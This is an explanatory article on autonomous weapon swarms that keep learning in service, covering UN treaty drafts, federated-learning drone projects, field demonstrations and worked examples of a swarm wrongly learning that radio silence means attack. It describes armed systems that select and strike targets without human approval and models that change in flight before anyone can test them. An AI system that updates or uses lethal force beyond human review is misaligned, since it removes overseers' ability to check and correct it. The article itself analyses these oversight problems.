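# Online learning in autonomous weapon swarms: adaptation after losses, and the problems of testing and oversight

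## Swarms, learning and loss of contact

Online learning is machine learning that continues after a system enters service, so the system's behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use. An autonomous weapon swarm is a group of uncrewed, armed units that coordinate with one another and can attack without a person approving each strike. If such a swarm learned online, losing a few units could change how all the others behave. This worries military lawyers and arms-control diplomats because the swarm may return from a mission with different software from the version people tested.

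In a hypothetical case, twelve units are searching hilly country, and each sends the others a short radio message every second. An enemy shoots down three of them in the first half hour. Each time, the messages from the lost unit stop, and a little later a neighbour's camera records the wreck. The survivors' software learns to link silence with attack. Then a fourth unit flies behind a ridge that blocks its radio. It is undamaged and will be back in contact in a minute or two, but the other eight respond as they would to an attack. An engineer who inspected the swarm before the mission would have found no rule linking silence with attack, because the software learned that link during the flight.

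### Autonomous weapons and swarms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in 2012. This definition depends on what the weapon does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of a remotely operated drone may make every targeting decision, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

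Governments have worked on their own description of these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted a final version in September 2026. As reported in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), it covers one weapon or several working together, so it includes swarms. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day of talks, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A system still fits the description if people choose the category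 of target but the system selects the individual objects. So far, the description is not binding. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the treaty's review conference ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion, but no commitment to binding rules.

A swarm is several uncrewed units that adjust their behaviour to one another in pursuit of a shared task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) report in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that some experts would call two robots a swarm while others ask for at least forty. Mutual adjustment matters more than the number of units. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, separates swarms from "drones en masse", whose actions people coordinate directly or program in advance. The two are hard to tell apart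 by watching. Kallenborn's own example of a swarm is the display at the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which about a thousand drones formed moving pictures. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that an external computer commanded every drone and that the drones made no decisions, which would make them drones en masse by Kallenborn's definition.

A drone in a preprogrammed display flies its path whether or not its neighbours are still transmitting. In a swarm, each unit's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours' messages, so a missing message can change what it does. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarm algorithms as running separately on each robot, so the response to a missing message is usually not worked out centrally, but by each unit from whatever it has received.

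### Four kinds of adaptation

A policy is the rule that determines what a unit does in response to what it observes. It can be a list of instructions written by a programmer, or it can be a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In offline learning, training happens only during development and the parameters don't change afterwards, so engineers call the model frozen. In online learning, training continues after the system enters service. Legal writers call this in situ learning, and some point out that it changes how the system pursues its goal but not the goal itself.

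People who describe a swarm as "adaptive" may mean any of four things, and only two of them involve a change to the model.

The simplest form of adaptation is replanning by fixed rules. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which one robot acts as central controller and passes instructions to the rest. If an enemy destroys that robot, the one with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over. Kallenborn uses the term "self-healing" for a swarm adjusting its behaviour after losing units, which may need only a rule like this. The software does not change, so the same loss a year later would produce the same handover, even though the swarm can appear to have learned from the first.

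A frozen model can also respond to recent events if it keeps a memory of them. A chatbot, for example, can use a name the user gave twenty minutes earlier without any change to its parameters. A swarm unit could similarly keep a running record of the past hour's losses and behave more cautiously when they have been high. It would return to its old behaviour once the record was empty.

Between missions, the units land, technicians collect the recordings, and a training run on the ground changes the model's parameters for the next flight. This is online learning as defined above, because the system keeps learning from its own operations. But the model stays fixed during flight, and there is time to test the new version before it flies.

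When updates happen during a mission, the software changes its model's parameters in flight. A unit might compare what the model predicted with what happened, correct the parameters, and send the correction to the other units by radio. The new version may start controlling a weapon before anyone on the ground has seen it. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS addresses this case specifically. Under it, states would ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters, but the term probably refers to limits such as target type, area and duration. If so, the model's parameters could change considerably without breaching the provision.

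Memory and updating are the easiest of these to confuse from outside, and an example with invented numbers shows the difference. In it, a unit stops searching whenever *w* × *n* is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of neighbours that have gone silent in the past hour and *w* is a parameter that training has set at 0.3. After three silences the product is 0.9, and the unit keeps searching. A fourth raises it to 1.2, and the unit stops. This is a frozen model with a memory, because *n* changes while *w* stays at 0.3. After an hour in which no neighbour goes silent, the unit again needs four silences before it stops searching.

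If learning during the mission raises *w* to 0.6, two silences are enough (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). They are still enough after a quiet hour, after a night in the hangar and on the next mission, until someone restores the old value or further learning changes it. In the toy case, a technician could read off the new *w*, but a real network may have millions of parameters, and generally no single one represents the weight of a silence.

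### Why units fall silent

Loss of contact is the end of communication with a unit or an operator, whatever the cause. Most causes are ordinary. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and signals weaken with distance until the receiver cannot pick them out. Batteries run down, antennas break and software crashes. Other transmitters on the same frequency, including friendly ones, can drown out a message. This is called interference, or jamming when an opponent does it on purpose. Contact can also end because an enemy has destroyed the unit.

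Swarms can also lose contact for reasons of their own. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that coordinating very large numbers of robots risks collisions, blocked lines of sight and lost communication. They also describe swarms in which commands pass through "squad leaders", each responsible for a group of other units. If one leader failed, a whole group of working units could be cut off.

In all of these cases, the other units observe only that an expected message has not arrived. A unit can send a message to report a low battery or a damaged motor, but a missing message does not show why it is missing. Designers of computer networks have long faced the same problem, since a machine waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other machine has crashed or is just slow. The usual remedy is a time limit, after which the software treats the silent machine as lost. A short limit makes the swarm write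 off units that are only behind a hill, while a long one leaves it relying on units that no longer exist. The fault may also be in the listening unit, because a unit whose receiver has failed hears nothing from any of its neighbours.

Later evidence can distinguish some causes of silence. A unit blocked by a ridge regains contact when it comes out from behind it. Jamming tends to affect many units in the same area at once and raises the noise at their receivers, whereas the destruction of one unit usually leaves the other radios working. In swarms that coordinate partly by sight, a camera may show that a silent neighbour is still flying. Other causes may remain indistinguishable. A unit with a dead battery and one that has been shot down both stay silent for good, and unless a sensor recorded what happened, the survivors' records of the two will match. Receiving a signal does not prove that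 the sender is healthy either, since opponents can spoof radio messages as well as jam them, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note.

Kallenborn points out that a swarm's link to its operator may use different frequencies from the links between its units, or a different method altogether. Jamming can therefore cut one without the other, and a swarm may still be fully coordinated when no person can reach it.

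### The fallback rule

Traditionally, someone decides before the flight what an aircraft will do if it loses contact, and it does the same thing whether a hill, a jammer or a broken antenna caused the loss. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force's 96th Test Wing gave the standard example in Nextgov's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow’s AI-powered swarm drones, ships*, saying that earlier autonomous drones followed simple instructions, such as returning to a predetermined location after losing contact with the operator. He called such software "very deterministic", with instructions like holding a given throttle setting, flying at a given airspeed and turning 30 degrees.

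Testers can try a rule that sends an aircraft home when it loses contact before deployment and expect the same behaviour in the field. Commanders know where the aircraft is heading, and the rule does not change after losses. But an opponent who can jam the link can force the aircraft to abandon its mission. Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, gave this as a reason for more autonomy, saying that militaries are building AI-powered drones that can carry out their missions without communicating because jammers can sever the connection. Preprogrammed behaviours have a related limitation in swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli liken a robot's library of such behaviours to the standing procedures that military personnel follow. Both make responses more predictable, but the library becomes harder to apply as missions grow more complex, and it contains no response to a situation that nobody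 programmed for.

Learned control is one way round this, and Hamilton described an early example. In July 2023, at Eglin Air Base in Florida, an AI program flew the XQ-58, a high-performance uncrewed aircraft. People gave the program an objective, and it set the throttle, bank angle, altitude and dive angle itself. The learning he described took place in simulation. In flight, conventional code would switch the program off if it commanded a manoeuvre beyond a set limit, such as 80 degrees of bank when the maximum was 70 (Hamilton said he was making up these numbers). His example concerns how one aircraft flies, and does not show that anyone has replaced the lost-contact rule with a learned response, let alone one that changes in flight.

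Such a response could let a unit whose neighbour has gone behind a ridge wait two minutes and carry on, where a blanket rule would have ended the search. But to do better than the blanket rule, the policy has to act differently for different causes of silence, so if it mistakes the cause, the weapon does the wrong thing. A return-home rule cannot go wrong in this way because it ignores the cause. If the learned policy is frozen, testers can at least present it with the same silence a thousand times before deployment and record what it does. If it updates during the mission, the policy may have changed between the first silence and the tenth, and two units with different histories may respond differently to the same silence.

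## What learns in the field today

Some armed drones already use software that learns from combat, but most of the learning that companies describe publicly happens on the ground and involves images. In Ukraine, drones run small image-recognition models on cheap chips. Developers can quickly retrain these models as the battlefield changes, using recordings from their own operations or images from social media, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

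This is retraining between missions. By contrast, the swarm that learned to link silence with attack would update its model in flight, and the update would affect what the units do as well as what they recognise.

### Federated learning

The simplest way to retrain a model on new recordings is to copy them all to one place. Armies often can't do this, because the footage is secret, the links are slow or an enemy is jamming them. In federated learning, each unit or ground station trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends out only the changes to the model.

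A round of training begins with every site holding the same copy of the model. Each site then trains its copy on its own examples. For image recognition, the software compares the model's guess about a picture with the label a person gave it, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this many times. The copies drift apart, because one site has seen snow and another has seen mud. Each site then sends its new parameters to a computer called the aggregator, which averages them:

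w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters from site k, n_k for the number of examples that site trained on, and n for the total number of examples across all sites. Σ means that the aggregator adds up the results from every site. Sites with more data have more influence on the average, w. The aggregator sends w back to the sites, each site replaces its own copy with it, and the next round starts.

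In an invented example, three ground stations train on 100, 300 and 600 pictures, and their values for one of the model's parameters end up at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The stations' shares of the data are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new shared value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. All three stations continue from 0.44, including the first, whose own training had produced 0.20.

If the largest station loses its link, the aggregator can average the two stations it still reaches. The total falls to 400 pictures, the shares become 0.25 and 0.75, and the shared value is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The lost link has changed the model, even though the model was not trained to respond to lost links. The disconnected station keeps an older version, so the force is now running two versions of the model.

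The formula works for any kind of parameters, including those of image detectors and policies, and it spreads mistaken lessons the same way as correct ones. It also does not specify when training happens. Sites could run one round a week in a depot, or aircraft could run one every few minutes in flight. How close a federated system comes to the scenario therefore depends on which model it trains and when.

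### Scaleout and the FEDAIR project

Much of the public detail about military federated learning concerns Scaleout, a company that researchers from Uppsala University in Sweden founded in 2018. In 2025 NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, DIANA, selected the company for a project called FEDAIR (Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon). Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* puts the support at 100,000 euros, plus training and access to test sites. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, describes the problem the project is meant to address: sensors in the field gather data that could train AI systems, but that data is currently sent to a central server, which is a security risk and may be impossible when an enemy contests the network.

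TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, an Italian news report, describes how the models are meant to be updated. Drones and pilots' tablets run small models and occasionally send selected updates to computers at a platoon or company command post. Those computers retrain the models with information from several sources and send back new versions when a link is available. Hellander gave the example of a model trained in a desert that works badly in a city. He hopes to release several new versions within a single day or operation. At that pace, a long operation could end with a different model from the one it started with, although each drone's model would stay fixed during flight.

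Oracle supplied the computers in FEDAIR, which are rugged portable machines made for use away from data centres. Oracle says they served as aggregators at local command centres and kept units synchronised when the link to central command was down. Oracle, which sells the machines, gives no figures for how much the models improved.

Hellander described how updates are made and approved in an interview for TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Software picks out the camera frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. A computer at the site retrains the model on these frames and tests it against a benchmark. The new version can then run in shadow mode, alongside the old one but without controlling anything, before an operator approves it. Hellander said that small aircraft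 typically only run the model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on a ground node or a more capable computer nearby. He added that learning aboard the aircraft exists in research, but "uncontrolled mid-mission retraining creates serious assurance problems".

Scaleout goes further in a sales brochure, *Sovereign Edge AI Software*, claiming that a drone that loses its signal in mid-mission "continues learning" and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. If so, the model would change during a mission, when nobody could reach the aircraft to check it. But Scaleout names no aircraft or test in which this happened. In Hellander's procedure, a person labels the pictures, so a drone flying alone would need some other way to find out whether its guesses were right. His interview is probably the better guide to current practice, since he sets out the procedure step by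 step and admits a limit that the brochure leaves out. Still, the brochure suggests that the company sees training in flight as something to offer customers.

A second difference is in distribution. Scaleout writes in a technical post, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), that its platform can send new model versions to single drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". This is compatible with Hellander's account if an operator approves each version first and only the delivery is automatic, but the post does not mention an approval step.

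In June 2026, Scaleout described a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force that tested what happens when a site loses contact. Tom's Hardware reports that the network had one ground node at an air base and another, a laboratory computer, in Uppsala. The testers degraded the Uppsala node's connection and then cut it. The node went on analysing images and choosing frames for later labelling. When the link returned, it sent its backlog in an order set by a fixed rule, beginning with a "heartbeat", the short message that shows a machine is running.

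Also in 2026, Scaleout announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that makes artificial training images. AI Verse's software, GAIA, generates realistic, labeled images of battlefields, so developers can train a first model before they have much real footage. Scaleout's system would then improve the model at the sites that use it. The intended uses are surveillance and spotting hostile drones. This plan is narrower than the headline of Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, which suggests weapons that teach themselves to fight. The article draws on a company statement and reports no test of the combined system.

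### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026 a drone running Scaleout's software selected and bombed an armoured engineering vehicle on a snow-covered test range in Sweden. The flight was part of ALMA, a BAE Systems Bofors programme to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it attacks. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several objects and ranked the vehicle as the most valuable. The search and attack together took under 320 seconds. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone meets the definition used for autonomous weapons, at least on a test range.

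The drone did all its processing on board and did not need a link, but TechRadar reports that it kept one throughout, so the flight did not test how it behaves without one. There is little independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware relies on another outlet's report and on Scaleout's own video and posts, and BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its release about the event. Tom's Hardware also notes that the demonstration came before any NATO order or use in combat.

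Scaleout's technical post describes the engineering of a flight in the same part of Sweden, at −18 °C. Tom's Hardware treats this flight as separate from the BAE demonstration, but Hellander told TechRadar that the −18 °C test was the one with BAE, so both may have been part of the same event. The aircraft was an Airolit S1 carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that hobbyists can buy. The computer ran YOLOv8 Nano, a compact neural network that finds and names objects in pictures.

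That network was the trained part of the system. Scaleout describes the rest as conventional software, with a scoring formula that ranks the objects found and an ordinary feedback controller that steers the aircraft. If the target drops out of view, the drone flies to where it last saw the target and keeps looking, but the model stays frozen. Scaleout claims on its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, to have enabled drones to "learn and operate" in the Arctic. The technical post describes no learning in flight, only training at ground stations, each of which would use the data its own battalion had gathered.

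Retraining the image model can still change what the drone does. If a new version recognises a type of vehicle that the old one missed, the scoring formula may rank that vehicle first, and the drone will fly to a different target. But the image model could not learn to treat a neighbour's radio silence as a sign of attack, because its input is a picture. To learn that, some trained part of the system would need a record of which neighbours had stopped transmitting and control over what the drone did next.

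### Swarms in Ukraine and on trial

The Arctic test involved a single aircraft, and Scaleout called coordination between several drones the next step. Other companies already have small swarms in combat. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, gives the fullest comparison of Ukrainian, Russian and American systems.

In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with a single operator controlling one scout drone and two bomber drones. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the drones coordinate with each other to determine which attacks first and when. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

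Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. The drones fly themselves to an area chosen in advance and circle there, staying in radio contact. They attack only on the operator's command, and only targets the operator has identified. The Straits Times gives no number of drones for Pasika, but describes Ukrainian suppliers in general as using swarms on a small scale. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of several dozen drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that connect them are hard to expand.

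The American trials have also used few drones. According to Auterion, which supplied the software, one operator used three armed drones to hit three separate targets in a live-fire test in Florida on 13 January 2026, under a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge (*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, Inside Unmanned Systems). The operator selects the targets and the software, called Nemyx, does the rest. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Nemyx had already coordinated 20 drones in an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 and 10 in a demonstration in Munich that December. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the design can support hundreds, far more than it had shown.

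With Nemyx, if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The Straits Times suggests that Ukrainian forces may already be using this feature. A fixed rule is enough for this handover, and the company's description doesn't mention training. The rule also needs no information about why the drone was lost, since the target needs a new attacker whether the drone crashed or was hit.

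The fixed rule that coordinates Russia's V2U attack drones can fail when one drone loses track of another. Each drone has wings of a different colour, which marks its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind may follow it. The report does not give the size of these groups or describe people's role in directing them.

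The Straits Times describes a mistake in which a V2U drone reacts when a neighbour is missing, without knowing why, and its error passes down the line of drones. The drone in this account follows a fixed rule and does not learn, so engineers can reproduce the mistake on a test range and correct it.

Swarms can also share data without learning from it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a trial called AWE26 in which British, American and Australian drone swarms shared data. A drone that receives a report from another country's drone may change course because of it, but its model stays the same unless it is also trained on the report.

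None of these accounts describes a swarm whose model changes during a mission. But they are weak evidence of what the systems contain, since most are short and many depend on what the makers chose to say. A company could retrain its image models every night without a reporter hearing of it. Learning in flight would be more unusual, and a firm looking for customers would have some reason to advertise it, as Scaleout does in its brochure, but an army that used it in combat would have reason to keep quiet about it.

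### Learning during an engagement

*Attritable multi-agent learning* (Cybenko and Hallman, 2021) argues that autonomous systems facing capable opponents will have to adapt through online learning, quickly enough to improve within a single engagement. It proposes swarms that learn partly by losing units. "Attritable" is a military term for equipment cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some of it.

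The reasoning rests on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a standard problem in machine learning. If every unit always does what has worked best so far, the swarm cannot learn whether something else would work better. It can learn this by having some units try alternatives, but those units will often do worse. In a laboratory that only wastes time, but in combat the unit may be lost. Cybenko and Hallman accept that the swarm may sacrifice some units in this way, provided that the rest can still carry out the mission.

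The surviving units must then agree on what they have learned, even though some may be broken or under enemy control and sending false reports. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine agreement problem, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Cybenko and Hallman suggest using methods related to blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. They illustrated the trade-offs with simulations based on epidemic models.

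Of the work discussed here, this proposal is closest to the scenario. It describes a swarm of expendable units with a model that changes during the fight and learns from losses. When a unit tries something new and then goes silent, the swarm has to judge whether the experiment caused the silence, and the scenario shows that judgement going wrong. If the unit has only flown behind a hill, the swarm may abandon a behaviour that was working. The proposal is a research aim, however, and the evidence offered for it comes from simulations, not flights. In 2026 Hellander still described onboard learning as something that exists in research.

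More recent work shows that a swarm can adapt a good deal in flight without retraining. *Flying by Inference* (Arshid, Krayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for drones that divide a list of places to visit among themselves. Before the flight, a slower program works out good plans for many sample missions. The researchers use these to build a model of how a good plan divides the places, orders them and moves between them. In flight, the swarm considers several possible actions and picks the one whose expected result is most like the slower program's plans.

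The planner measures the resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In an invented example, expert plans lead to situation A with probability 0.9 and to situation B with probability 0.1. One action would give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence from the expert plans of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A second action would give 0.8 and 0.2, a divergence of about 0.04, so the planner chooses the second.

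As the drones observe more, they update their estimates of the situation and change their choices, but the model they learned from the expert plans stays the same. The planner is therefore a frozen model with a memory. Arshid and colleagues tested it mainly in simulation and also checked its predictions against recordings of real flights. Their drones are unarmed, and the planner is designed to visit every place efficiently without collisions.

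### Loss of contact in the public record

No source on these systems describes a weapon swarm that learned to treat loss of contact as an attack. Hellander, who gives the most direct account of what a current drone does when its link fails, told TechRadar that it follows a response approved in advance, which may be to continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. Nemyx and the V2U do react to missing neighbours, but no report suggests that either learned to do so.

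The parts of the scenario exist separately. Scaleout retrains models on operational data and combines what models at different sites have learned, but the documented training happens on the ground and improves image recognition. Swarmer and Auterion have drones that coordinate attacks, but have not publicly described them as learning in flight. Cybenko and Hallman proposed combining coordination and learning in combat, but tested the idea only in simulation. These sources cover a handful of companies and trials and would not include a secret programme, so they cannot rule out the existence of such a swarm.

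## How loss of contact comes to count as attack

A swarm can learn to treat silence as a sign of attack through ordinary statistics, without any fault in its code. The software uses observations, such as which neighbours stopped transmitting and where they were. Each event has a label that records its cause, and the software updates its estimate of the probability of attack when a new labelled event arrives. A unit starts to act as though it were under attack when that estimate reaches a threshold. Poor observations, wrong labels and bad updating can each make the estimate wrong, and the threshold determines whether the estimate changes what the unit does.

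### From silence to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. With A for an attack and S for a silence, it is:

P(A | S) = P(S | A) P(A) / [P(S | A) P(A) + P(S | not A) P(not A)]

P(A | S) is the probability of an attack given a silence. P(A) is how often attacks happen, P(S | A) is how often an attack ends contact, and P(S | not A) is how often contact ends when there is no attack.

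In an invented example, a swarm flies over open farmland and is attacked in 10% of cases. Contact ends in 80% of attacks and in 5% of other cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are attacks, and contact ends in 80 of them. Contact also ends in 45 of the other 900. Attacks therefore account for 80 of the 125 losses of contact, so the probability that a loss of contact came from an attack is 80/125 = 0.64.

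The swarm then moves into hills, where contact is lost in 30% of the cases without an attack. Those 900 cases now produce 270 silences, so the probability that a silence means an attack falls to 80/350, or about 0.23. If the software still uses the 5% it learned over farmland, it will calculate 0.64. Attacks are as frequent as before and cut contact as often, so an engineer who checked only the records of attacks would not find the outdated number, which is the rate of lost contact when there is no attack.

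A frozen model can keep making this mistake for as long as the swarm stays in the hills. A swarm that learned online could detect that many silent units regained contact a minute later, and raise its 5% estimate towards 30%. This is an advantage of online learning, though it also introduces errors of its own.

Whether the difference between 0.64 and 0.23 matters depends on the threshold. Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, work out such a threshold for a simulated drone whose radio link has got worse. The cause may be a jammer or an innocent drone using the same frequencies. The drone sees only the quality of the link, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and asks its partner to transmit with more power if the belief is high enough. A larger loss from false alarms raises the threshold, and a larger loss from missed jamming lowers it. The full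 formula also includes the cost of the extra power and the gain in data rate. If the two losses were all that counted, it would reduce to:

threshold = false-alarm loss / (false-alarm loss + missed-detection loss)

The simulations set these losses at 1.2 and 6, which would give a threshold of 1.2/7.2, or about 0.17. A unit in the hills would then respond even with the correct estimate of 0.23, so its outdated estimate would make no difference. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5, and the unit would respond only because its estimate was out of date. In the simulation the response is a stronger radio signal, so a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm by an armed unit could ruin a mission or kill someone, so the ratio of 1.2 to 6 does not apply there.

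### Learning from counts

The simplest way to learn how often a loss of contact means an attack is to keep a tally. Suppose the software starts with a record of ten losses, two of them caused by attacks, so its first estimate is 2/10 = 0.2. Statisticians call this starting point a prior. It may come from ten real events, or from a designer's judgement expressed as if it were ten events. Each new loss adds one to the total, and if an attack caused it, one to the number of attacks as well.

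An enemy then ambushes a swarm of twelve and six units go silent. If the software counts six attacks, its estimate of how often silence means attack rises to 8/16, or 0.5. If it counts the ambush once, the estimate is 3/11, or about 0.27. The six losses share a cause, so they don't provide six separate pieces of evidence. Six counts would be reasonable if the units had been lost in six ambushes on different days. Silences can also share a harmless or technical cause, since a single disrupted link can cascade into a loss of communication across the whole swarm, according to *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025).

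Sharing data between units can make the overcounting worse. Each of the six survivors may record all six silences and send its tally to the others. If the software adds these tallies without checking whether they describe the same event, it counts one ambush as 36 attacks.

| How the ambush enters the record | New estimate | Harmless losses needed to return to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One event | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | 4 |
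| Six events | 8/16 = 0.50 | 24 |
| Six events from each of six survivors | 38/46 ≈ 0.83 | 144 |

The last column shows how long the mistake lasts, measured by the number of harmless losses the swarm needs to get back to where it started. A swarm that counted the ambush once needs four, which it might have within the hour, but a swarm that needs 144 is unlikely to have that many before it lands.

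Software could group losses of contact that occur close together in time and place, but it would then count two real attacks that happened near each other as one. A designer also has to decide how quickly the software should discount old events. If it never discounts them, a long record from farmland will dominate for hours after the swarm has reached the hills, but if it discounts them too quickly, the latest ambush will outweigh everything before it.

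Engineers face the same choice with failure detectors, programs used to judge whether another computer on a network has crashed. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, tested thirteen of them on a worldwide research network (◇P is a class of detector). One detector, 2W, uses a short history to pick up sudden changes in delay and a long one to retain information from stable periods. When detectors had up to half a second to detect a crash, 2W was the best choice in 12 of 16 combinations of conditions and accuracy measures. With less time, the choice depended more on the conditions, and no detector was best in every case.

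Some of these detectors output a level of suspicion that rises the longer a message is overdue, and let whoever uses them set the threshold. This is close to what a swarm unit would need, but the level indicates only whether the other machine may have stopped, not why.

### Missing and guessed labels

The tally depends on knowing which losses were attacks. A simulation program has this information because it causes the losses. In the field, a unit that loses contact behind a ridge can report what happened once it comes out, but a destroyed unit cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) describes a method for training drones to continue after losing team members. A lost drone's last action stays in the training data, and the drone contributes nothing after that. With a real unit, the record of the last action may be lost with the aircraft.

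Suppose a swarm loses contact with 20 units during a mission (the numbers are invented). Twelve of them return. Of the eight that don't, an enemy shot down three, and the other five crashed or ran out of power. Attacks therefore account for 3/20 = 0.15 of the losses of contact. Software that labels every missing unit as attacked will estimate this share at 8/20 = 0.4. Software that learns only from the 12 units able to report will estimate it at 0/12 = 0, as if attacks never caused a loss of contact. Both procedures use their data consistently, and more data of the same kind would not correct either estimate.

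Looking for wreckage helps only partly, because a neighbour's camera can show that a unit is on the ground without showing what or who brought it down. In Ukraine, an executive at the drone maker Frontline Robotics named friendly fire and the effects of Ukraine's own electronic warfare as one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to Polsat News' *Ukraińscy żołnierze niszczą własną broń. Robią to w jednym celu* (2026). The total number of such losses is unknown. If a swarm detected its own side shooting down a unit, the label "attack" would be literally correct, but the swarm would learn something false about the enemy.

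When the cause of a silence is unknown, software can label it with its own best guess. This technique, called self-training, is useful in image recognition, but here it can turn an early error into a lasting one. Suppose the software labels an unexplained silence as an attack whenever its current estimate is at least 0.5. After counting the ambush as six events, its estimate is 8/16, or 0.5, so it labels the next silence an attack, which raises the estimate to 9/17, or 0.53. After ten unexplained silences the estimate reaches 18/26, or 0.69, even if dead batteries caused all ten. If the software had counted the same ambush as one event, its estimate would have been 3/11, or 0.27, and it would have labelled the same ten silences harmless, ending at 3/21, or 0.14.

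A more careful program would count each unexplained silence as a fraction of an attack equal to its current estimate. At 8/16, it would add half an attack to the count and one case to the total, giving 8.5/17, which is still 0.5. The estimate would stay the same, as it should, but the larger total would make later evidence correct it more slowly.

Some research on detecting jamming already uses guessed labels. *JamShield* (Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for Wi-Fi networks that switches to a different algorithm when its performance drops. To choose the new algorithm, it groups recent measurements by similarity and uses the groups as labels. This works if jammed and normal measurements look different, but if a ridge affects the measurements in the same way as a jammer, the detector will put both cases in the same group.

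Some wrong guesses about a silent unit can be corrected later. *Asynchronous Implementation of Failure Detectors with partial connectivity and unknown participants* deals with computers that move around. When one moves out of range, its old neighbours suspect that it has crashed and report this to others. When it reconnects and receives the report, it sends out a correction, which spreads in the same way. In a learning swarm, a message like this would restore the missing unit to the list of working neighbours, but it would not undo an update that the others had already made because of the silence. To reverse the update, the software would need a record of which event produced it.

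Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that autonomous systems need complete and accurate data that match the data used to develop them, and that conflict makes such data hard to collect. Holland Michel concludes that some failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A swarm that learns from its losses will have difficulty collecting such data, because the events it most needs to learn from also destroy the records.

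### Learning from survival

A swarm can also learn to react to silence without labels or any estimate of whether it is under attack. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its policy to favour actions that tend to precede high rewards. If part of the reward depends on how many units survive, the program will learn whatever behaviour correlates with survival.

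*UC-PSRO* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mission succeeds when a large enough share of the original units is alive and close to the objective, and fails when the share still alive falls below a set limit. A unit that runs out of fuel counts as no longer alive, so it moves the swarm towards failure even if no enemy was involved. Each unit observes only the nearest teammates it can reach by radio, but it also receives the current probability of losing communication. A real unit flying among hills would have to estimate that probability.

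An invented example shows how the reaction could form. When a neighbour goes silent, a unit can carry on searching or stop, and its software keeps a score for each choice, starting at 0.9. After each silence, the software moves the score for the choice the unit made halfway towards the share of the swarm that survived the next ten minutes. The first silence comes during an ambush. The unit carries on, half the swarm survives, and the score for carrying on falls from 0.9 to 0.7. At the next silence, stopping has the higher score, so the unit stops. This time the neighbour is only behind a hill and every unit survives, so the score for stopping rises to 0.95.

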